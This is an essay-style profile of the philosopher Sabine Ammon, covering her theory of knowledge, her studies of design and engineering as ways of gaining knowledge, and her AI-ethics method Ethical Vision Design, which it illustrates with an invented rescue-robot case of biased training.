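# Sabine Ammon: philosopher of design knowledge and the ethics of technology

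## From architecture to a theory of knowledge: training and doctorate, to 2009

Sabine Ammon is a German philosopher who works on the ethics of technology and on how designing and engineering produce knowledge. She now belongs to the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW) at the University of Tübingen. According to the IZEW's profile *Prof. Dr. Sabine Ammon*, she was a professor at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) from 2019 to 2026. Her first monograph is a work of epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and has little to do with technology. In it she developed the view of knowledge that she later applied to the work of architects and engineers.

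### Education and first publications

Ammon studied architecture and philosophy at TU Berlin. According to the author's note in *Transforming tacit knowledge*, her paper on architectural drawings, she made study and research visits to the University of London, Harvard University and ETH Zurich, and also designed buildings as a freelance architect. A short biography from St. Petersburg Polytechnic University, *Sabine Ammon*, adds a stay at the Research Institute for Philosophy in Hanover. TU Berlin awarded her a doctorate in philosophy in 2008, according to the author's note in *Comprender el conocimiento* (2012), her Spanish article that covers much of the same ground as the thesis. The St. Petersburg biography dates the dissertation to 2009, the year it came out as a book, *Wissen verstehen* ("Understanding Knowledge").

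She had been working towards it since at least 2005. Ammon's list of publications, *Verzeichnis der Publikationen* (2016), includes two papers from that year on the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, one of them already titled *Wissen verstehen*. In 2007, Ammon, Heineke and Selbmann published an edited volume, *Wissen in Bewegung* ("Knowledge in Motion"). The three editors thought that people who spoke of a "knowledge society" paid too little attention to how many kinds of knowledge there are and which kinds dominate the others. Their contributors wrote about indigenous knowledge and Western science, the origins of counter-knowledge, and scientists' part in biopolitical controversies.

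Ammon's own chapter sketched what she called post-pluralism. She explained the need for it more fully a few years later in *Knowledge, the context distinction and its impact...* (2011), a paper on why philosophers and sociologists of science have so little to do with each other. Philosophers who accept many kinds of knowledge can describe each kind, she wrote, but have trouble explaining how they interact. An expert's knowledge may displace a layman's, alter it, or be altered by it. Describing these interactions requires a theory in which knowledge can change, and she did not think the usual definition of knowledge could provide one.

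### Justified true belief, discovery and justification

That definition of knowledge as justified true belief has its roots in Plato. By this definition, a woman knows that it is raining if it is raining, she believes that it is, and she has good grounds for believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in a very short essay. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good grounds for it, yet hardly anyone would say that he knew it.

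Philosophers have been repairing the definition ever since, and Ammon thinks this has distracted them from asking whether it was a good place to start. It covers only knowledge of the form "S knows that p", which excludes knowing a person or a city, knowing how to do something, and much of what people know through drawings and diagrams. Philosophers who use the definition have paid little attention to historical change, though what counts as knowledge in one century may not in the next. They also treat knowledge as a kind of belief, which she doubts. A person can know an established doctrine without being convinced of it, and reference works and artefacts contain knowledge that is not any particular person's belief.

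The example of the doctrine is not strong, because a defender of the definition can say that someone who knows the doctrine knows that its followers hold certain views, which is an ordinary true belief about them. Reference works are harder to explain away, and they matter more to Ammon's later argument.

A second inherited idea is the distinction between discovery and justification, which Hans Reichenbach made famous in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). A mathematician finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. Reichenbach called the first the context of discovery and the second the context of justification, and he limited epistemology to the second. Philosophers were to produce a "rational reconstruction", a logically ordered version of the result and its grounds, and leave the study of the actual thinking to psychologists. As Ammon points out, this gave philosophy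 of science its own domain. It also gave philosophers a reason to ignore what historians and sociologists were finding out about research.

### Carnap's building and the image of the crystal

The term "rational reconstruction" came from Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle of logical empiricists, and the first part of *Wissen verstehen* begins with him. In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), Carnap set out to fit all present and future knowledge into one system. He started from sense data and used the new formal logic to define every other concept, step by step, from a few basic ones, so that the concepts form a family tree. One can then trace any meaningful statement back down the tree to experience. Carnap classed statements that pass this test as knowledge and the rest as metaphysics. Ammon (2009) gives this approach generous credit. To explain how knowledge could be objective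 and the same for everyone, earlier philosophers had needed large assumptions that no experience could check, whereas Carnap built with language, which people share from the start.

Drawing on her training in architecture, Ammon also reads the *Aufbau* (the word means a building-up) as a product of its time. The Vienna Circle and the Bauhaus were in contact, and she finds the same longing for clarity in both. Architects were rejecting ornate façades that hid wretched tenements, and philosophers were rejecting a metaphysics that seemed just as overdecorated. Mies van der Rohe drew towers for Berlin with glass curtain walls, and Bruno Taut showed a building of tinted glass at the 1914 Werkbund exhibition in Cologne. Ludwig Wittgenstein, looking back on his early philosophy, remarked that the order of logic had seemed to be of the purest crystal. Ammon uses the crystal as an image for an ideal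 of knowledge that is clear, pure and sharply bounded, but adds that glass houses proved hard to live in.

Ammon's book then devotes a chapter to each of six critics of that ideal. The later Wittgenstein tied language to its use, so that comparing a sentence with experience already requires taking part in a practice. W.V.O. Quine argued that we test statements against experience as a connected body, so no single statement has its own separate evidence. Thomas Kuhn described revolutions in which scientists reorganise what they had counted as knowledge, whereas Carnap expected knowledge simply to accumulate. Susanne Langer found a cognitive role for emotions, Goodman analysed sign systems outside language, and Hilary Putnam denied that there can be facts without values.

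Quine's and Wittgenstein's criticisms are more serious than Langer's and Goodman's because they attack the test itself. Langer and Goodman mainly show that the test excludes a great deal, and Carnap had a reply to that in his preface. He argued that emotions and drives may lead a scientist to a thesis, but that she must justify it by the understanding alone. A good part of the case against him therefore depends on whether discovery can be separated from justification.

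### Understanding as construction with signs

Goodman, who had started out from a close study of the *Aufbau*, was among the philosophers who gave up on the concept of knowledge. In *Reconceptions in Philosophy and Other Arts and Sciences* (1988), he and Catherine Elgin proposed replacing it with understanding. The second part of Ammon's book is about their proposal.

A sign, in Goodman's broad sense, is anything that stands for something, such as a word, a picture, a diagram, a map, or a model. Signs work only in systems with other signs. To understand is to construct successfully with them, and Ammon explains how this works through Goodman's earlier problem of how to justify the rules of inductive reasoning. People change a rule if it leads to an inference they will not accept, and they drop an inference if it breaks a rule they will not change. The resulting agreement between rules and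 inferences justifies both. John Rawls later called this state reflective equilibrium.

Goodman and Elgin extended the procedure to every sort of understanding, from listening to a piece of music to running an experiment. When a new sign fits badly into an existing structure, a person adjusts the sign, the structure or both until they fit together. Old and well-tried signs are harder to change than recent ones. Consistency, relevance and usefulness all count, in proportions that vary with the case. Truth counts too, but is no longer treated as absolute. The aim is "rightness", which Goodman and Elgin described as "a fitting into a context or discourse" rather than a match with an independent reality. They offered no general criterion for it. The balance is also temporary, since new findings can upset it and the standards by which people judge a fit may change.

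This answers several of the complaints against Carnap, since it covers pictures as well as sentences and treats change as normal. But Ammon sees the old problems return in a worse form. Holism spreads, because a change at one point in a web of signs sets off others elsewhere. Rightness depends on the situation. Understanding is partly creative, as Ammon discusses in a chapter on understanding by designing, so it also depends on the person who does it. All these influences enter the delicate search for a balance, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

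### Letting the genesis of knowledge back in

In the third part, Ammon traces the cause to something Carnap's and Goodman's theories have in common. Both were meant to draw a clear border between real insight and error, and both left out the circumstances in which insights arise. Carnap could leave these out because he dealt with finished results, but a theory that treats understanding as construction has to include them, since constructing is how an insight comes about. Ammon concludes that Goodman's account must include the genesis of knowledge, but that the premises he took over make this impossible.

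Ammon's solution is a processual theory of knowledge, in which how knowledge comes about is part of what makes it knowledge. She also refuses to drop the word "knowledge". Goodman and Elgin had used "understanding" for a skill, a process and what the process achieves. Ammon uses it only for the process and calls the result knowledge, which she describes as "a snapshot of permanently evolving processes".

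The division of terms lets Ammon separate what a person has understood, which lasts only as long as that person keeps using it, from the manifest knowledge in textbooks and encyclopaedias, which specialists have debated, simplified and standardised. It also lets her explain how a society can lose knowledge while its books survive. If people can no longer carry out the understanding the texts presuppose, the texts are only a collection of data.

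The drawback of this view is vagueness. If knowledge is a passing state of a process, its border with what is not knowledge moves and in places fades. Ammon argues that the crystal's admirers created the difficulties by demanding a pure and sharply bounded knowledge, which forced everything onto one side or the other. Epistemologists, she says, will have to live with a degree of uncertainty. Her final section is titled "Knowledge after the crystal".

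Ammon does not want to call everything knowledge, and early in the book she complains that the term has been inflated to include emotional, political and religious knowledge. That makes the vagueness more awkward for her than she allows. Carnap may have drawn his border in the wrong place, but readers could at least ask which side of it a disputed claim fell on.

### Whether the origin of a belief can justify it

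Two chemists might arrive at the same formula, one in a dream and the other after months of trials. How they found it has no bearing on whether it is correct. This is the usual reason for separating discovery from justification, and any theory that treats how knowledge arises as part of knowledge has to answer this objection.

Ammon replies that "discovery matters for justification", because searching, probing, testing and assessing go hand in hand. This is convincing for the chemist with the trials, but not for the dreamer. The chemist's tests took place during the discovery, so a philosopher who studies only the published formula will miss some of the grounds for it. Reichenbach could accept this point about the trials, since the reasons he wanted philosophers to reconstruct may turn up at any stage of research. Ammon has a good argument against treating discovery and justification as successive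 stages, but she has not removed the difference between what causes a belief and what supports it. Her own theory seems to need that difference, because she must be able to say which parts of the discovery process tested the result and which merely came before it.

Philosophers have meant several things by the distinction between discovery and justification. In its description of a research project on the distinction's history, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science lists some who reject it altogether, others who find several distinctions within it, and others who want an account of justification to include aspects of discovery. Ammon's reasoning supports the last, more modest position. She sometimes goes further, for example when she calls the separation "a severe misunderstanding".

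Ammon also argues that many problems of the traditional theory vanish once it includes discovery again. The theory then no longer neglects pictures and historical change, but knowledge still depends on situation and person. She now treats this dependence as a feature of knowledge that philosophers should describe. That may be the right attitude, but it means she has decided to stop counting the dependence as a problem.

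Ammon's account also risks relativism. She answers that a construction can fail despite every effort, because the new element doesn't fit, fits only with consequences nobody can defend, or doesn't fit for long. Other people must also take up the construction and test it again. These constraints are real, but a determined group with a false theory can satisfy them for quite a while by adjusting everything else. Ammon denies that knowledge is purely a social construction, but her denial would be stronger if she said more about how the world itself makes a construction fail.

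### The later debate on understanding and knowledge

The book drew at least four reviews. Lars Leeten titled his 2010 review *Konturen einer „Epistemologie des Verstehens"* ("contours of an epistemology of understanding"). Another reviewer, the Swiss philosopher Christoph Baumberger, later edited the collection *Explaining Understanding* (2017) with Ammon and the American epistemologist Stephen Grimm. By then understanding had become a widely discussed topic. Ammon's chapter, which Philosophie.ch's bibliography *Sabine Ammon* lists as *Explaining Understanding, Understanding Knowledge*, has both terms of her doctoral work in its title.

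Much of this debate is about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Philosophers of science have tended to think so. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, quotes Peter Lipton, for whom it is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Pritchard, in *Knowledge and understanding*, rejects this, arguing that people sometimes understand without the relevant knowledge and sometimes have the knowledge without understanding. For example, a small child who hears from a firefighter that bad wiring burned the house down would know the cause but have no idea how wiring could start a fire. The question is still open. Christoph Kelp gave a knowledge-based account of understanding in the 2017 volume, while Höhl (2024) holds that understanding is an ability and not a type of propositional knowledge.

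Ammon's position fits awkwardly into this dispute because most of the participants use "understanding" to mean a state of the person who understands. In a chapter of the 2017 volume (abstract on PhilPeople), Baumberger and Georg Brun set out conditions for understanding that resemble those of justified true belief: the theory must answer to the facts, and the person must grasp it, be committed to it and have justification for it. Ammon had wanted to get away from that pattern. She treats understanding as an activity and knowledge as its result, so neither is a kind of the other.

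The case of the child and the firefighter still poses some difficulty for Ammon, because she also holds that there is no knowledge without understanding. In the same article, she mentions knowledge that she applies successfully but does not understand. The two statements are compatible if the understanding can be someone else's, as when the child's knowledge comes from the firefighter's understanding of the fire. On that reading, Ammon's thesis is about where knowledge comes from, and a person can know a good deal that she has never understood herself.

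## Designing as a way of gaining knowledge, 2009 to 2018

After her doctorate, Ammon held research and teaching posts at the University of Basel, BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg and TU Darmstadt, according to St. Petersburg Polytechnic University. She now studied the knowledge that architects gain by designing. With Eva Maria Froschauer she edited *Wissenschaft entwerfen* (2013), a volume on design and research whose contributors wrote on topics including Frank Gehry's digital tools and the models of Herzog & de Meuron. In the subtitle of her own chapter, *Wie Architektur entsteht* (2013) ("How Architecture Comes About"), she introduced the phrase she has used ever since, "designing as an epistemic practice".

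She returned to TU Berlin on an EU-funded Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship and in 2017 was still affiliated with Darmstadt. That year she and Remei Capdevila-Werning published *The Active Image*, a collection on pictures and models in architecture and engineering. In 2018 she completed her habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, with a work on the epistemology of design.

### The bedsheet and the awning

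In *Perspektiven architekturphilosophischer Entwurfsforschung* (2015), Ammon complains that hardly anyone has studied how architects design, although they regard designing as central to their profession. Some architects treat it as an intuitive act that nobody can analyse. Others try to standardise it, and care more about improving the process than about observing it. Philosophers have mostly neglected it. Many of them regarded engineering, including architecture, as applied natural science, and the old division between discovery and justification placed designing under discovery, which philosophers were not supposed to study.

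Ammon argues that designing cannot be defined by its product, as whatever comes before a new artefact, because this definition is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because people can make new artefacts without any designing worth mentioning. For example, someone on a hot summer day might make an awning by tying a string to each corner of a bedsheet and stretching it between trees.

An architect designing a permanent awning for a building project must place and shape the fabric so that it still gives shade as the sun moves. She must calculate whether the structure and its ground anchors will hold in a storm, and choose a material that will last for years and fit the budget. She can rarely satisfy all these demands at once, so she runs through scenarios and checks how one choice affects another. She then decides what matters most, and her values influence that decision.

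An artefact can exist without designing, as the bedsheet shows, and designing can take place without producing an artefact. Many sound designs remain on paper because the architect lost the competition, could not agree with the client or could not find the money. Ammon concludes that philosophers should study designing for its own sake and stop explaining it by its results. Designing is distinguished by a task that is complex and in some way new, and by a designer who anticipates the result by planning. A potter who makes the same vase again is therefore not designing, and neither is an artist who works entirely by intuition.

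"Artefact" here means the finished object. If drawings and models also count, designing nearly always produces one. Ammon's three marks also come in degrees. Whoever hung up the bedsheet had to guess where its shadow would fall, which is a modest kind of planning, so the example shows two ends of a scale more than a sharp boundary.

### An epistemic practice

Ammon uses the phrase "epistemic practice" in three senses. The first is the thesis that designing is itself a way of gaining knowledge, with its own strategies, and that one can fully understand these strategies only by following designers' activity.

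The phrase also stands for a method of justification. Ammon applies the processual theory of her first book and wants to justify design knowledge by how it came about, because the drawings and models are usually no longer visible by the time there is a finished statement to examine. Finally, the phrase describes a research perspective. A philosopher who adopts it examines the techniques, materials, notations and conversations through which a design gradually develops, and looks for the points where designers test it.

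Ammon holds that only a justification from the design process can effectively show that designers have knowledge of their own. Her thesis and method therefore depend on each other somewhat too closely, and a sceptic will reply that she has picked the one test her thesis is sure to pass. The research perspective offers a way to answer this objection, because observers in a design office can find out whether anyone there tests anything.

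In 2015 Ammon supported her case by comparing designing with experimenting. The Latin *invenire* could mean either discovering or devising, and German has clearly separated the two only since the eighteenth century. She also drew on the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that all knowledge comes from some practice. He thought that engineers and physicians settling a single case proceed in basically the same way as scientists establishing generalisations. The work that leads to a house may be similar to the work that leads to a formula, even though the results look nothing alike.

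### Why designing is not experimenting

Two years later, Ammon warned against taking this comparison too far. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön had described designing as a series of experiments. An architect changes a shape, the change has consequences she did not foresee, and she responds with another change. Design schools have reason to like this description because they are under pressure to show that they do research. In *Why Designing Is Not Experimenting* (2017), Ammon argues that it harms them because it judges designing by the standards of natural science, so any part that does not resemble an experiment looks inferior. She now uses Dewey against Schön. If people probe and try things out in every practice that produces knowledge, the fact that architects do so does not make designing a form of scientific experiment.

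Her evidence comes from the ethnographer Albena Yaneva, who observed a team at OMA, Rem Koolhaas's architectural office, as it designed an extension to the Whitney Museum in New York. Ammon finds three differences between this kind of design work and experimenting in the strict scientific sense.

The first concerns repetition. Scientists expect another team to get the same result from the same experiment, but if another team of architects designed the same building, people would call it plagiarism. Michael Graves, OMA and Renzo Piano made very different proposals for the Whitney, though the requirements also changed over the years.

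Unlike experimenters, designers also work on something that does not exist yet and may never exist. The museum, for example, turned down OMA's proposal because of its cost. Ammon borrows Goodman's term "null denotation" for pictures and models that refer to nothing, and says that all the sketches, plans and calculations in an architect's office are of this kind during the decisive stages.

The third difference is that an experimenter seeks truth, while a designer seeks rightness, the successful fit that Goodman and Elgin had made the aim of understanding. Ammon remarks that nobody would say, as a scientific claim, that a gas turbine is true.

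Ammon's argument from repetition wrongly compares repeating an experiment with starting a whole design commission afresh. Repeating an experiment means asking a fixed question again. The equivalent in a design office is a second engineer checking whether the beam in the drawing will carry its load, and that engineer should get the same answer as the first. Ammon's remark about the turbine does not prove much either. Statements about a falling stone can be true even though the stone itself is not the kind of thing that can be true, and the same applies to statements about how hot the turbine will run.

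The difference in the object is the most convincing of the three. Designers have no building to examine, so they must try out their ideas on drawings and models. Ammon's account of design knowledge depends on what they can learn from these.

### Thinking with a soft pencil

In an essay on thinking with a 6B pencil, Ammon attacks the legend of the napkin sketch, which encourages the view that a sketch merely copies a picture already in the designer's head. If that were so, designers could learn very little from sketching. Alec Issigonis is supposed to have invented the Mini on a napkin during a business lunch. The trust that keeps his sketches told her that the famous drawing was not on a napkin, and that he made it in about 1963 or 1964, years after the car's development, to illustrate a friend's book. Alvar Aalto does seem to have drawn his Wolfsburg church on a napkin in 1958. But he had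 just designed two churches in Finland and entered a Danish competition with similar ideas, so he was showing his clients ideas he had already worked out.

To show what sketching can do, Ammon reinterprets a case from the design researcher Gabriela Goldschmidt. A student named Larry had to design a kindergarten for an L-shaped, slightly sloping plot. His teachers had praised his plan, based on a grid of cubes, but he disliked it because it resembled his classmates' work. Out of ideas, he wrote his signature over and over along the edges of a blank sheet. After a while he noticed that the loops enclosed a space. He went over them with a soft pencil, tried the shape out on a small outline of the plot, and then drew it much larger in the middle of the page.

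On a second sheet the lines became walls and staircases, and Larry worked out how the rooms would fit the slope and where the entrance should go. On a third he worked on the construction, drawing dotted lines for the underside of the roof and small solid circles for the supports, and did sums in the margin. By the time he presented the finished design, he had forgotten about the signature, and he explained that right angles were too hard for small children.

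Larry found the shape of the building on the paper rather than copying a picture in his head. Ammon describes what followed as drawing inferences in a literal sense. A line on the page is an assumption. The designer adds further lines to find out what follows from it, and draws variants over one another to compare them.

The tools influence how designing proceeds. A soft pencil leaves blurred lines that commit the designer to very little, which helps while the design is still open. A hard pencil slows the hand down and makes it more exact. Ammon calls the arrangement of designer, tools, techniques, notation and drawings a "milieu of reflection", and thinks its rules also validate the inferences designers make in it.

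The claim about validation fits Larry's later sheets much better than his first. Once a line stands for a wall at a certain scale, he can infer that a staircase does not fit, and he would be wrong to go on as if it did. Seeing a room in a signature is a lucky observation that gives him no grounds for thinking the room would suit children. Ammon concedes in a note that early sketches follow fewer rules than plans do. The 6B pencil therefore helps most with finding ideas, and designers do most of their checking in later, more precise drawings.

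### How designers check their work

Yaneva's report from OMA describes an episode in which the architects do check something. The position of an escalator was causing trouble, so an architect named Kunlé moved it in the large model, which also contained artworks and visitors, and asked his colleagues whether they liked it. They told him to "scope" it. He used a modelscope, an instrument like an endoscope, to look inside a smaller model with a tiny paper escalator. The group discussed what they saw and went back to change the large model.

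Yaneva interpreted this as an experiment, but Ammon sees it as one of many techniques designers use to control an evolving design. The small model showed how the escalator affected movement through the whole building, and the large one showed what the space around it would be like. Architects generally choose a scale to suit the question. At 1:500 they can study a building's place in the city, and at 1:5 a detail of its construction.

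Planners also compare variants, or run through scenarios to see which factors make a difference. The criteria for choosing often emerge during this process, as they did with the escalator. To find mistakes, planners check floor plans against sections and elevations, and software can now do some of this by detecting parts that clash. Ammon says the insights become stronger when different drawings and models lead to similar results.

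How much agreement between results strengthens the case for a design depends on where the results come from. If a team has misjudged the number of visitors, its plans, models and calculations may agree and still be wrong. Ammon accepts that the real check on a building comes only once it is built and in use. By then the exploring is over, and any lessons benefit the next project, which may be why the profession values experience so highly.

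Engineers test their designs in advance because, as Ammon says, nobody should discover during construction that a bridge collapses when it vibrates, or learn a train's braking distance from an emergency. Drawing on the philosopher Klaus Kornwachs, she distinguishes these tests from experiments. An experiment shows whether an effect falls under a general law, while a test shows whether a rule works, that is, whether a given action will achieve a given result.

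The distinction is useful, but it does not help Ammon to extend her conclusions from architecture to engineering. She assumes they carry over because the two fields design in similar ways. But engineers can often build a prototype and measure it while the design is still changing, so they have something real to consult. Ammon mentions full-size mock-ups of façades and replies that architects use these only to examine particular problems, in isolation from the systems the façades will belong to. This is a fair reply for façades, but not for a prototype car, which engineers can test as a whole on a track.

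### The consortium on knowledge dynamics

In July 2016 a consortium on "knowledge dynamics" began work at TU Berlin, with Ammon as its spokesperson. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded it with €1.4 million for three years. It studied how knowledge arises in engineering and reaches industry and society. TU Berlin's press release *Wie das Wissen in der Technik entsteht* (2017) lists six subprojects, two of them associated. The engineering partners were the departments of machine system design, industrial information technology and materials engineering. Historians of technology and researchers on entrepreneurship and innovation also took part.

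One case was the development of a brake system for commercial vehicles. The researchers wanted to know how far engineers can use simple test set-ups to describe and assess a complex real system. They planned to use a rig for part of a brake lining, a hydraulic simulator of the road and an actual vehicle. A piece of lining on a rig is easy to control but lacks most of what happens to a brake on the road. The sequence suits the question well because engineers can compare the rig's results with those from a real vehicle and find out which also hold for the vehicle.

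Another subproject at TU Berlin studied why many components keep failing even though the causes are well known. It examined whether engineers make too little use of this knowledge, whether they can access it, and how much of it can be formalized. Ammon's earlier account of how a society loses knowledge suggests that old damage reports may be only data to the engineers who now consult them.

Ammon's own project was about design software in mechanical engineering, with examples from the car industry. The DFG's project record, *From Artefacts to Knowledge-Facts*, names programs for computer-aided design, engineering and manufacturing, and later also AI. It treats these programs both as containing knowledge built in by their makers and as tools that engineers use to gain new knowledge. The makers' assumptions can therefore enter a product without the engineer noticing. Ammon hoped to expose these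 assumptions while a design was still under development, an aim that prepared the way for her later work in ethics. Her articles on machine learning also came out of this project.

Ammon produced several publications and talks with the engineers. She, Rainer Stark and others studied knowledge in student projects with fixed milestones. In 2017 she and Henning Meyer spoke about simulation models as tools for gaining knowledge. In 2018 they presented a case study of validation by simulation, test bench and hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects a real component to a simulation of the rest of the machine. That year Ammon, Stark, Meyer, Claudia Fleck and three others also published a conceptual framework for analysing knowledge dynamics in engineering. Ammon returned to testing in *Design Methods and Validation* (2021), her chapter for a handbook on the philosophy of engineering.

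Simulations are especially hard to check. Ammon observes that they often represent things that do not exist, and suggests that some are closer to designing than to experimenting. If so, agreement between a simulation and other models has the same weakness as agreement among an architect's drawings. Including a real component in the loop partly corrects this, because the component's behavior does not depend on what the programmers expected.

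### Applied science and lucky designs

Ammon told TU Berlin's press office that the consortium would dispel the cliché that engineers only apply what other disciplines, above all the natural sciences, have found out. She counters that engineers have their own methods, procedures and knowledge practices. In *Methods as a Form of Engineering Knowledge*, Eckert and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that methods are a distinct type of engineering knowledge, with explicit "how-to" knowledge of procedures at its core, and that even Walter Vincenti's influential classification of what engineers know does not properly accommodate them.

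Someone who thinks of engineering as applied science can accept much of this. A harbour master who calculates tomorrow's high tide also learns something new about a particular case, but he is still applying what others discovered. To refute the applied-science view, Ammon needs design knowledge that nobody could derive from science this way, and the escalator is her best example. The architects at OMA had to work out the criteria for a good position while they compared positions. The same will be true of most products that have to meet competing demands, but it is less clearly true of a narrow question such as whether a brake disc will crack.

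Ammon argues that designing produces knowledge, but she does not claim that this makes it a science. She says that designers learn mostly about the case in hand and often pass on the more general part as unspoken know-how. To turn that into a body of explicit knowledge, somebody has to step back from the work and check, order and generalise the results.

Another objection is that a design can work even if nobody gained knowledge in making it. Suppose a builder guesses the thickness of a beam, and the roof stays up for a hundred years. If a design is right simply because it fits and works, his guess was right, and Ammon would seem to have to call it knowledge. This is Gettier's problem applied to design. Her answer has to be that rightness belongs to the process as well as the result. The builder's guess would then not count as knowledge, because he skipped the repeated checking, revising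 and discarding of options through which designers reach what she calls "reliable knowledge".

I think this answer succeeds against the lucky builder, but it makes Ammon's account look more traditional than she intends.

The argument depends entirely on the checking. A defender of the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief would make the same point by saying that the builder had a true belief without justification. The argument also leaves unclear how to judge designs that pass every check and then fail in use, since they were right by the process but wrong by the result.

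OMA's museum extension is the reverse case, since it was never built, yet the architects apparently learned where to put an escalator in it. Their finding is easiest to state as a conditional: if the escalator stood there, visitors would move through the building more easily. The architects can know this even though the building does not exist, which helps Ammon's main thesis. But such a conditional is true or false, so she cannot treat truth as a concern only for experimenters.

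## The Berlin chair, the ethics of AI and the move to Tübingen, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, the year after her habilitation, Ammon became professor of knowledge dynamics and sustainability in the technological sciences at TU Berlin. The professorship shared its theme with the consortium she had led since 2016. Her post belonged to both the institute for machine tools and factory management and the institute for philosophy and the history of literature, science and technology. This suited her because she wanted to study engineers at close range.

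Ammon had argued that architects' values influence their designs. If the same is true of engineers, ethical questions come up during the design process, and a philosopher who waits for the finished product addresses them too late. Much of Ammon's work in Berlin was about how to address them earlier.

### Research and teaching in Berlin

Ammon headed the Berlin Ethics Lab, whose full name, according to St. Petersburg Polytechnic University, was the Berlin Ethics Lab for Responsible AI and Responsible Human-Machine-Interaction. Its members came from fields ranging from computer science to the humanities. They aimed to build practical solutions to ethical problems into a technology from the start of its development. One of their main subjects was robots that work alongside people.

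She also belonged to the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities' working group on responsibility, machine learning and AI. The group asked who is ethically and legally responsible when people use automated systems for decisions such as credit scoring, and who can and should check such systems. In 2020 the group and the lab together produced a booklet, *KI als Laboratorium?*, by Ammon, Beck and colleagues. In one essay, the computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and the legal scholar Bertram Lomfeld proposed that AI systems should give socially acceptable reasons for their decisions.

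In May 2023 Ammon and Benzmüller taught a five-day course in Berlin on the ethics and epistemology of AI. About 40 students from seven universities took part, according to the University of Bamberg's *International block course by TU Berlin and U Bamberg* (2023). They worked in five groups, one of which asked whether Replika, a companion chatbot, causes social harm. The others worked on language models that might make legal texts accessible to more people, chatbots that give medical advice, the handling of fake news, and the ethical design of health apps. The groups' reports were due in August.

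Ammon was also scientific director of the Berlin Ethics Certificate, which TU Berlin, Freie Universität, Humboldt-Universität and the Charité, the city's university hospital, offer jointly. Freie Universität's course list for winter 2025, *Ethics (Berliner Ethik-Zertifikat)*, includes a module on reflecting on technology and science, in which students could choose courses such as a seminar on AI in theoretical philosophy or a lecture course on sustainability.

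### Ethical Vision Design

In her essay in the 2020 booklet, Ammon explains a method she calls Ethical Vision Design. It responds to a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change while it is new, when nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. Around 1900, for example, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but few people foresaw what cars would do to cities. When people found out, they had already built the roads, suburbs and factories.

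Ammon applied this to the AI of 2020. Nobody could say what the products would look like in ten, twenty or thirty years, but the scope for shaping them was greatest then. Her solution is to examine the ideas developers already have, before there is a product, about what it will do and what sort of world it will belong to. She calls these ideas visions and thinks their influence on the result can hardly be overestimated. She mentions spaceflight and nuclear power as technologies that visions drove forward.

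The method has four steps, which a team repeats as the project develops: analysing the vision behind the technology, intervening on ethical grounds, working out new options for development, and carrying out ethical tests. Ammon wants engineers and ethicists to do this together, inside the project, and people from the wider society to take part in the design. She describes the steps only briefly and explains the method mostly through an invented example.

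### The rescue robot that overlooked people

The example is written as an article in the *Berliner Zeitung* of 12 July 2035. Berlin's fire brigade has a self-learning robot, RESCUE-3, that gets people out of burning buildings. In December 2030 it brought a large share of the patients to safety in a fire at the Charité, and it has since been exported successfully. A study of five years of large fires then finds that the robot has been overlooking members of ethnic minorities more and more often, so that dark-skinned people have a much smaller chance of rescue. The developers had avoided cloud computing because of its privacy problems, so the robot kept training locally, and on data from Berlin it became better and better at recognising light-skinned people.

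The detail about privacy is the best part of the story because it shows how a choice made for a good ethical reason contributed to a harm the developers had not thought about. Anyone checking a list of values one at a time would have marked privacy as satisfied and missed the harm.

Ammon first looks for remedies in the algorithm. Developers could supervise the robot's learning, test its behaviour regularly, or build ethical norms into the system. Testing would help only if the testers checked each group's error rate separately. Suppose the robot meets 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people and at first misses 10 per cent of each group, or 100 people in total. After local training, it misses 2 per cent of the light-skinned people (18) and 40 per cent of the dark-skinned people (40). The total has fallen from 100 to 58, so someone who checks only the overall error rate will conclude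 that the robot has improved.

She then turns to the division of labour between human and machine. RESCUE-3 replaces firefighters, and its developers assumed that it should. They could have built a tool that supports the crew and leaves people to decide the rescue strategy and whom to save. This alternative is attractive, but the recognition problem would remain, because in thick smoke the crew would depend on what the tool detects and could not choose to save someone it missed.

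Finally, Ammon returns to the social problem behind the project. The aim is to keep people from burning to death, but a rescue robot comes into action only when the fire is already raging. Better buildings, new materials, or design software that catches planners' mistakes might stop the fire from spreading or prevent it altogether. In her postscript, the fire brigade has an improved robot, RESCUE-unlimited, that does not discriminate, but nobody needs it because the fire at the Charité never happens. Extensive building work has made the hospital safer, and new technology detects fire risks early.

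This last view of the project is the most interesting and the hardest to put into practice. A team with a grant for a rescue robot can retrain the robot, but it cannot spend the money on renovating a hospital, and it has a strong incentive not to conclude that the robot is unnecessary. Ammon wants the analysis to take place inside the development process, where people are least free to act on that conclusion. Funders would have to ask whether the robot is needed before they choose the project. That would fit her wish to bring ethics into basic research, but it would make Ethical Vision Design partly a method for funding bodies.

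### Speculation and lip service

In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized the ethics of nanotechnology for speculating about imagined futures. He argued that ethicists start from a mere possibility and then treat its consequences as if they needed attention now, which distracts from more pressing problems. Nordmann was not writing about Ammon, but RESCUE-3 looks like an example of what he was criticizing.

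Ammon can reply that she is not predicting anything. The visions already exist in research proposals and company presentations, and they influence what engineers build whether or not they come true. Some of the questions her story raises can also be answered now. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. A team in 2020 could have tested its own recognition software for the same disparity immediately.

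The reply is a better defence of the method than of the example. Ammon invented both the robot and its failure, so she knew in advance what the analysis would find. A harder test would be to start from a real project's documents and find an assumption its developers had missed. Her essay reports no such test, so it gives no evidence that teams who use the method build anything different.

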